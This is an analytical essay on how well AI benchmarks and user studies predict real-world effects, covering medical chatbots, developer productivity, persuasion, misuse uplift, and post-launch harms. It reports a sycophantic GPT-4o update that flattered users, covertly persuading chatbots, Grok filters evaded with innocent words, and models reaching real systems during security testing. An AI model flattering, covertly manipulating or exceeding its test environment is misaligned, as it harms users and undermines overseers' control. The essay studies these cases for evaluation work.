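Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten invented medical cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the right answers beforehand. Three groups consulted a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

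When the models got the full case and answered alone, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

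The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost. The last row of the table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in the person's final answer, average number | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

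The models lost more than a quarter of their successes when they talked to a person instead of reading the full case. Even when a chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, people left it out of their answers about half the time or more. Llama 3 did best alone, Command R+ did best in conversation, and the people who used GPT-4o gave the best answers. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the top row would not have helped a developer choose among the three models.

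Part of the problem was that people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the person never added any more symptoms. People were also bad at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant, and people listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so people did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

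The participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 each, so they had less reason to persist than someone with a real headache. The data date from autumn 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three tested. But those three already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they worked alone, so better medical knowledge could hardly have raised that figure. A newer model would help people more only if it made better use of the conversation, for instance by asking about symptoms the person hadn't mentioned.

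### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. They used MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, and selected 236 questions about the conditions in their ten cases. The models mostly scored above the usual pass mark of 60%, and scored higher than the people using them in 56 of 60 comparisons.

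A model's score on exam questions about the conditions in a case was largely unrelated to how well people did on that case with the model's help. In several comparisons, the model scored over 80% on the exam questions, while the people using it scored under 20%. A developer therefore couldn't have accurately predicted people's results by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam score.

A simulated user is a second language model that plays a person. Bean and colleagues ran 300 conversations in which a simulated user acted as the patient, consulted the chatbot and then answered the same two questions. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which is closer to the human result than 94.9% but still far too high.

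The simulated patients also varied much less than people do. Ten simulated patients discussed each case with each chatbot, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Simulated patients and people mostly found different cases hard. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients' accuracy at choosing an action was 30 points higher on one case than on another, people's accuracy was only about ten points higher. The relationship was weaker for the other two chatbots and could have been due to chance. Simulated patients' accuracy at naming conditions was unrelated to people's for all three chatbots.

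OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids this problem because it starts with real people's messages, but it ends before anyone reads the model's reply. To predict what happens after someone reads the reply, a developer needs to test with people or simulate them much more accurately.

### Safety for a particular user

A chatbot can give unsafe advice when it doesn't know enough about a person, and a tester without that knowledge can fail to notice. For example, advice to skip breakfast is harmless for most people but can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin.

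In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety ratings depend on who the user is. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for one of these clients.

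The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. Scores for clients with low vulnerability were between 5 and 6, so giving the grader information about the user did not by itself lower the scores.

An average score can hide this difference. Suppose 70% of the people who ask a health question have low vulnerability and get answers that score 5.5, 20% have medium vulnerability and get answers that score 4, and 10% have high vulnerability and get answers that score 3. The average is 4.95, almost the same as the generic rating, even though one person in ten gets an answer that is somewhat unsafe for them.

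People often mention their circumstances when they ask for advice, so Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five facts about the client to each question. In one version they chose the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention, and in the other the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither version fully closed the gap between the two ratings.

The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the grader's instructions, and nobody formally checked the grader's ratings against human experts' ratings. The study also didn't observe anyone acting on the advice. But the remedy takes little extra work, because a developer can take answers it has already collected, rate them against several profiles, and report each group's scores separately.

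### How much faster developers think they are

Software developers can judge a chatbot's answers about code better than patients can judge its answers about their health, but developers may still misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each task.

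The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and after the study they thought it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have forecast 76 minutes with it and taken 119. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.6 and wrong about the direction of the effect.

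The developers' mistaken memory of their speed should worry testers more than their mistaken forecast. A forecast is a guess about the future, like a shopper's stated intention to buy. But these developers had just done the work and still misjudged their speed, so a pilot that asks users whether a tool saved them time can get the wrong answer.

In August 2025, METR began a follow-up using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the original developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%. Both estimates are compatible with anything from a large time saving to a 9% slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) objects to posts that present the 18% as a finding, because METR considers the data unreliable.

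The follow-up had problems because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse.

Holding back tasks from a study can make AI look much less useful than it is. Suppose 100 tasks would each take the same time without AI, and AI cuts that time by 5% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 23%. If developers hold back 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps most, the study will find a saving of only about 11%.

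The follow-up therefore changed the likely direction of the result but did not establish its size. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, and is redesigning the experiment. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic. Kwa starts from the company's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

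Developers' forecasts may still be useful for comparing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the follow-up data and estimated that AI made developers 12% faster on tasks where they had expected it to save substantial time, compared with 6% on all tasks. If that holds up, the developers had some idea of where AI would help most, even though their estimates of how much it would help were unreliable.

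People's estimates of their own gains from AI remain high. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the original trial was measuring a slowdown. The two studies involved different people and questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, which METR thinks may be because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, people can partly correct their estimates once they know how wrong similar ones have been.

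### Persuasion in a study and in ordinary use

Persuasion tests avoid the main weakness of medical exams because they measure people's reactions directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, AI moved their opinions by about 13 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9.

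The effect also appeared in another experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The advantage therefore depends on people being willing to read long replies, and these participants, who had volunteered for a paid study, may have been more willing than most.

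*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of AI's persuasive effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion over a longer period of more ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which AI openly tried to persuade them. The covert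 argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. A survey experiment makes sure that everyone receives the message, so it measures only how many accept it. To forecast the effect on the public, a researcher also has to estimate how many people will receive it and how much of the effect will last:

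average change in opinion = share of people who have the conversation × change per conversation × share of the change that lasts

If 5% of the public had a conversation that moved them by 13 points, and 15% of the change lasted, average opinion would move by about 0.1 points. (The 5% is invented.)

The field experiment doesn't show that survey experiments overstate persuasion by a factor of 21. The covert chatbot may have argued less forcefully as well as less often, and the open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. The open conversation's large effect supports the survey experiments' finding that one such conversation can change minds. Velez and colleagues object to using that finding to forecast the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone to have the conversation.

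Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that AI's persuasiveness in studies hasn't carried over to the real world at all. This is hard to establish, because a one-point shift in public opinion would be difficult to notice but could decide a close election.

Even a reliable measurement of opinions may not predict actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found sizable effects on political behavior. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that AI's effects on opinions and on behavior can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information are good at changing opinions but less good at getting people to act. A developer who ranked models by how much they changed people's opinions might therefore misjudge which one is most likely to get people to donate or sign a petition.

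### Equal benchmark scores and unequal work

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of models' abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then reported how six models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results by the standard they would apply to an employee, and none of the models met it. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

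A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two models' predecessors both scored 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new model improved on its predecessor by 17 points in this work and OpenAI's didn't improve, even though OpenAI's had risen to joint first place on the index.

A single index can hide differences in how models perform on particular kinds of tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee shows that the earlier OpenAI model scored two points higher than Anthropic's overall, but three points lower on software benchmarks. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks tend to contain only tasks that are easy to grade.

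Epoch's tasks come from one small employer, so they may not predict how useful a model is elsewhere. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, biology and chip design, but rated it poorly on software engineering. A buyer should therefore test models on the work it wants done. Even then, the test measures what the model produces, not what an employee produces with its help, and the medical study shows how much the two can differ.

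### Dangerous skills

For misuse, the relevant result is how much more harm someone could do with the model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call this harmful capability uplift in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They recommend measuring it with a human uplift study that also tests the model working alone. They divide the success rate of people with the model by that of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

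A written biology test measures only what a model knows on its own. It may overstate how much the model helps a novice, who has to ask the right questions, recognize the right answers and then do the practical work. Patients failed at both asking the right questions and recognizing the right answers, even with common illnesses.

But a trial with ordinary volunteers can underestimate the risk of misuse. Medical advice should work for the average patient, so it matters if many people give up after a few messages. With misuse, one determined person who keeps trying for months may be enough to cause a disaster. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that results from harmless tasks carry over to malicious ones. They also criticize AI companies' uplift studies for having too few participants and no control groups.

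The ratio is especially unreliable in small studies. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. But if 4% of people could succeed without the model, there is a 13% chance that nobody in a control group of 50 will, and the result would wrongly indicate that the ability is new.

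For ethical reasons, researchers have to replace a dangerous task with a safe one that requires similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that before anyone relies on the safe task, its results should explain, for example, more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. On average, people's stated intentions explain slightly more than 25% of the variation in their behavior, yet an unadjusted forecast based on those intentions can be several times too high. Results on a safe task could likewise rank models in roughly the right order of danger but give a badly wrong estimate of how dangerous any of them is.

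### When to trust a user study

Most of these tests overstated AI's effect on people, whether good or bad. Medical exams overstated how much chatbots help patients, and survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots threaten elections. Both kinds of test supplied something that is often missing in ordinary use, such as a full list of symptoms or 14 minutes of someone's attention. Tests can also understate an effect when they leave out the people it affects most. METR's follow-up left out keen users of AI, and generic safety ratings leave out vulnerable users.

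A user study should predict better than a benchmark when the result depends on what people tell the model or do with its answers. Its advantage is smaller when the model does the whole job and somebody checks the finished product. A user study also has to measure the result directly, because participants can misjudge it. METR would have reported a speed-up if it had only asked developers how much time they had saved.

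User studies share several faults with purchase-intention surveys. Participants have agreed to take part, and they usually do a task that someone else chose. In the medical study, everyone in the chatbot groups had to consult a chatbot, so the study can't predict how many people with a severe headache would consult one instead of calling a doctor. Short studies also miss what happens when people learn to use a system better, come to depend on it or forget what it told them. METR's original trial let developers bring their own tasks, but they were all experienced and worked on projects they knew well.

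Sales forecasters partly address this problem by multiplying a test result by the product's expected awareness and availability. A chatbot developer could likewise multiply the effect of a conversation by the number of people likely to have one. Until developers can forecast use better, that number will often be the least reliable part of the estimate.

None of these studies compared user-study results for several models with what happened to the public after each model's release, so nobody knows how large the remaining error is or whether it is consistent enough to correct for. The eight-week persuasion experiment comes closest, but its participants, too, were using a chatbot that researchers had built for them.

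User studies are also slow. Vaccaro and colleagues note that large ones can take months, while new models appear from week to week. They propose using past trials to work out how uplift rises with benchmark scores, then using that relationship to predict uplift for each new model. Developers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction is worrying. This is calibration with a reference class, and it needs trials of many models that used the same tasks and similar participants. The medical study covered three models, and a developer relying on their solo scores at naming conditions would have predicted that Llama 3 would help people more than GPT-4o.

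## Harms seen after launch and what testing had shown

Developers cannot test a system on the whole public, so a forecast of harm can only be fully checked after release. Developers rarely put such forecasts into numbers, but they leave documents that show what they knew before a launch, and regulators sometimes make them explain more.

The table sorts five well-known cases into four groups. The last column shows the factor people misjudged most in the harm formula (uses, chance of bad behavior, chance that the behavior causes harm).

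| Group | Case | Before | After | Factor misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected but discounted | Flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | Good scores, uneasy testers | OpenAI withdrew it within days | Chance of bad behavior |
| Detected but discounted | Grok's sexualized images, 2025–26 | xAI rated the risk "low" | Perhaps 3 million images in 11 days | Number of uses |
| Seen but not tested for | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | No standard test | Signs in 0.15% of users a week | Mix of uses |
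| Forecast and seen | AI-assisted hacking, 2026 | Tests showed a leap in ability | "Marked rise" in attacks from September | Number of uses |
| Forecast but not seen at the expected scale | Election deepfakes, 2024 | Warnings of a flood of fakes | A small share of misinformation | Number of deceptive uses |

In four of the five cases, the main mistake was about how people would use the system, which pre-release tests measure least. But these cases are famous because something surprising happened, and launches that go as forecast rarely make the news, so we can't tell from them how often tests fail.

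### The flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By that Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. It began withdrawing the update on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

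OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before launch. Results were generally good in offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and in A/B tests, which give the new model to a small number of users and compare their ratings and habits with other users'. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. No pre-release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI relied on the test results over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it now calls wrong.

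The A/B test may well have measured users' preferences accurately. People in the test seemed to like the update, and flattery is a likely reason. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and its early assessment was that this helped weaken the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company was therefore training and testing the model on much the same thing, whether users liked its responses. A model that had learned to please raters would pass, and a larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

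How much developers should trust their testers' hunches depends partly on how often testers think an update feels off and nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company makes 20 updates, two of them bad, and testers object to both bad ones and to six of the 18 good ones. An objection then means a one-in-four chance that the update is bad, which could justify a week's delay but probably not canceling the launch. OpenAI's post-mortem describes one objection and one bad update, so the rate can't be calculated from it. The company has nevertheless committed to blocking launches based on such impressions even when the A/B tests look good, and to testing for sycophancy before release.

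OpenAI also misjudged what people were using ChatGPT for. It wrote that people had begun to ask for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery is more likely to cause harm in these conversations, since praising someone's plan to stop taking their medication could do far more damage than praising a bad poem. The post-mortem is evidence of how the model behaved, but it doesn't estimate how many people came to harm.

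### A risk rated "low"

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it on its own website or on the social network X, where they can also tag the @Grok account to get a public reply. On December 23–24, 2025, xAI added a button to images on X that made it easier to edit them, including images posted by other people. Within days, users were getting @Grok to make sexualized pictures of real people, including children. Some got around the filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss".

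According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), xAI and X Corp., which runs X, had both written privacy impact assessments. (PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.) Such assessments record a company's judgment and needn't involve testing. xAI's assessment noted that someone could use the model to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. xAI relied on filters and on limiting how much people could do without logging in. But it rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them.

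The assessment also had nothing specific to @Grok. xAI reasoned that the account only gave people another way to reach existing features. This overlooks the fact that @Grok posts its images in public threads, whereas other people can see an image from the other versions of Grok only if the user shares a link. The same image from the same model is therefore likely to do more harm when @Grok makes it. X Corp. didn't update its own assessment, which covered an older image model, until March 2026.

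The best-known estimate of how many sexualized images Grok made comes from a nonprofit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It used an AI tool to classify a sample of 20,000 Grok images, and the tool labeled 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized. Applying that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made gives about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The center's estimate of 23,000 images of children must come from only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it wrong by a fifth.

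More seriously, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the center did not look at the prompts, so the 3 million total mixes altered photos of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. Even if only a tenth showed real people, Grok was making about 27,000 such images a day, far too many to call "periodic."

Both companies knew about the problem by December 28. xAI blocked such requests to @Grok on January 8 and to the other versions on January 14. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, found people in minimal attire in more than half of the images it sampled around the New Year, but in only about 10% by mid-January. Safeguards that xAI was able to add within three weeks thus seem to have greatly reduced the share of such images. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that robust safeguards from the start would probably have prevented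 the harm. The companies disagree with the findings and say they are taking all reasonable steps. As of June 2026, the Commissioner considered the matter unresolved.

### Distressed users

OpenAI had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm, but it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies, such as psychosis, to its standard pre-release tests only in October 2025, when it published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that with 800 million weekly users, these shares equal 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, respectively, with some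 people in more than one group.

In the same document, OpenAI reported how much an update to GPT-5 had improved its handling of these conversations, both on a set of deliberately hard test conversations and in live traffic. On the mental health test, for example, the share of unacceptable responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. In live traffic, OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65%.

| Kind of conversation | Bad responses left, hard test | Bad responses left, live traffic |
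|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 11% | 35% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 35% |
| Emotional reliance | 6% | About 20% |

A forecast that took the test results at face value would have correctly predicted that all three would improve. It would have been about right on suicide and too optimistic by a factor of about three on the other two. OpenAI had been testing for suicide the longest, which may explain the closer match, though three data points can't establish that. OpenAI released the test and live figures together, so nobody made a forecast in advance, and the hard conversations, like its Challenging Prompts, don't represent normal traffic. The live figure for suicide also includes the effect of other safeguards OpenAI introduced with the new model.

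These rates are uncertain. About 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless messages could produce that figure from false alarms alone. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Clinicians judging whether responses were acceptable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

These figures don't measure harm, either. Among 800 million people, many will be in crisis in any week whatever software they use, and some of them may feel better after talking to a chatbot. To find out how much distress ChatGPT causes or relieves, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it, or who used a version that responded differently.

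In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged and helped him. OpenAI denied that the chatbot caused his death. Seven more lawsuits followed that November, alleging, among other things, that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. A verdict in such a case could settle whether OpenAI is liable for one death, but it would provide little evidence of how many others there were or whether a different model would have prevented them.

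OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists stronger safeguards in long conversations among the improvements the company needed to make. OpenAI has since built a test from long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and it estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. People who depend on a chatbot emotionally are presumably among those who talk to it longest, so a test made of short exchanges would miss the users who most need those safeguards.

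### Hacking

Forecasts about hacking were more prominent than those about any other harm, and they have partly come true. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so capable of attacking software that it first gave it to selected organizations to secure their own systems. This program, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

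Outside testers confirmed part of the claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, but the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, calling Mythos "a real technical advance" but objecting that the reaction was unjustified because nobody knew enough about how its abilities would carry over to the field.

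Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguished finding vulnerabilities, which means spotting weaknesses in software, from developing exploits, which means working out how to use known weaknesses to break in. Much of the debate had treated these as the same skill. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it happened.

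The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that the search tools improved, because Glasswing also led companies to spend far more on the search. A company that runs the same tool four times as much might find three times as many flaws. Curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had reportedly already checked, was a better test. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms.

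In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking and cyber defense within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks by late September. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using Artex, the most prominent of the new attack tools.

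Attacks increased as forecast, but not quite for the reason that had made Mythos frightening. Testers had examined how difficult an attack a model could carry out. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found attackers exploiting no new weaknesses. They combined existing hacking software with cheap open models, or with access from illegal resellers. The speed, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) likewise describes attackers exploiting known weaknesses more quickly.

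More attempts can raise harm even without any advance in skill. As a hypothetical example, suppose human attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 5% succeed, for 50 break-ins. With AI they make 20,000 attempts, mostly against random targets, and 1% succeed, for 200 break-ins, even though the average attempt is one-fifth as likely to succeed. A benchmark that measures only the hardest attack a model can carry out would not detect this increase.

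Serious misuse also came before Anthropic's most alarming judgment, which was to hold back a model from general release because of its hacking ability. In November 2025, five months before announcing that model, the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations and had got into a few of them. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the *International AI Safety Report* similarly shifted from discussing cyber risk largely hypothetically in 2025 to describing real incidents in 2026.

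Security evaluations also caused incidents over the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during testing. In most cases the models used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials, much as the attackers did that autumn.

### The election that deepfakes didn't swamp

In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. Later that month, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

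The flood of AI election misinformation that many people expected did not follow. Meta said in December that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. That figure covers only what fact-checkers examined, and they may have missed convincing fakes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed recorded cases individually. Half involved no intent to deceive, such as when a campaign used AI to translate a speech. They argued that content similar to the deceptive cases could have been made cheaply without AI.

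This forecast came from experts and officials, not from a pre-release test, but tests can go wrong in the same way. Image generators could produce convincing fakes, and forecasters seem to have assumed that if AI made fakes easy to make, people would make and believe many more of them. If people who want to mislead voters already have enough material, another easy source of it adds little.

### Wrong forecast or useful warning

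A predicted harm may also fail to appear because the prediction led people to prevent it. Sales forecasts can change what a company does too, but developers forecast harm in order to prevent it. If a developer predicts 1,000 harmful images a month, adds a filter and then sees 50, the forecast may have been too high or the filter may have worked.

Counting blocked attempts helps to tell these apart. If the filter stopped 950 requests for such images, the forecast was about right. If it stopped only ten, hardly anyone was trying, and the forecast was far too high. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the 2024 US election. People clearly wanted such images, but the count doesn't show how many of them wanted to fool anyone. It can also overstate the number of people trying, because one person may try again ten times after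 a refusal, or understate interest, because people who know about a filter may never try.

Tools without the safeguard also offer evidence of its effect. In 2024, people could avoid ChatGPT's refusals by downloading an open image generator that lacked them. If refusals were what prevented the forecast harm, much of it should have occurred through those other tools. It mostly didn't, which suggests that the forecast was too high and that refusals only partly explain why there was less harm than predicted.

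Mythos is harder to judge because Anthropic's restrictions and the record number of patches may have prevented attacks between April and September 2026, or the danger may have been smaller than the company thought. OpenAI's safe release of GPT-5.5, a natural comparison for skeptics because it matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks, doesn't settle the question. Epoch AI explains that the version of Mythos Preview Anthropic gave its partners was much better at developing exploits, so releasing it might not have been safe. Several of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models, and some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5.

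The attacks since September offer a better comparison, if somebody collects the data. The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Researchers could therefore compare organizations that follow such practice with similar ones that don't, provided that AI tools attack both. If the two groups suffer equally many attempts but the careful organizations suffer far fewer break-ins, the precautions are working and the threat is real. If neither group sees many attempts, there was less to prevent. (The groups must be alike in other ways too, since a bank and a village school attract different attackers.)

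Timing can also help show whether a safeguard worked. The share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell steeply around the dates when xAI imposed its restrictions. This is decent evidence that the restrictions had an effect, though public outrage and the end of a fad may also have contributed. A developer would have stronger evidence if it introduced a safeguard in some countries a few weeks before the rest.

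Forecasts are much easier to check if the forecaster writes down two numbers in advance, one for what will happen with the safeguard and one for what will happen without it. In the filter example, the developer might forecast 1,000 harmful images without the filter and 50 with it. Seeing 50 confirms only the second number, but the developer can use the count of blocked requests to test the first. A forecaster who hasn't written down both numbers can claim that the warning was right if the harm occurs, or that it prevented the harm if it doesn't. Market researchers face the same temptation to protect their forecasts when they blame a client's advertising for disappointing sales.

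### Counting harm

Harm often leaves no record, and the records that exist mostly cover what someone noticed and reported. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents that draws on news coverage. Its entry on Grok, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), shows some of the difficulties with such records. This single entry covers about 3 million images, so anyone who counts entries gives the whole episode the same weight as one bad answer from a chatbot. The entry's AI-generated summary also describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, although the estimate behind that figure did not separate images of real people from images of imaginary ones.

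The number of incidents on record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports

Incident databases can show that a kind of harm exists but not how often it happens, because they record neither the total number of uses nor the share of harms that go unreported. Suppose that in one year the number of uses doubles, the harm per use halves and journalists become twice as likely to cover each case. The database will show twice as many incidents, although the total harm hasn't changed.

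The share of harms that people report can be tiny. X Corp. told the Canadian investigators that by March 6, 2026, it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. If only 1% of the estimated 3 million images came from Canada, and only a tenth of those broke the rules, that would still be 3,000 images, and 126 would be about 4% of them. xAI said it could not reliably produce a figure for the stand-alone version of Grok.

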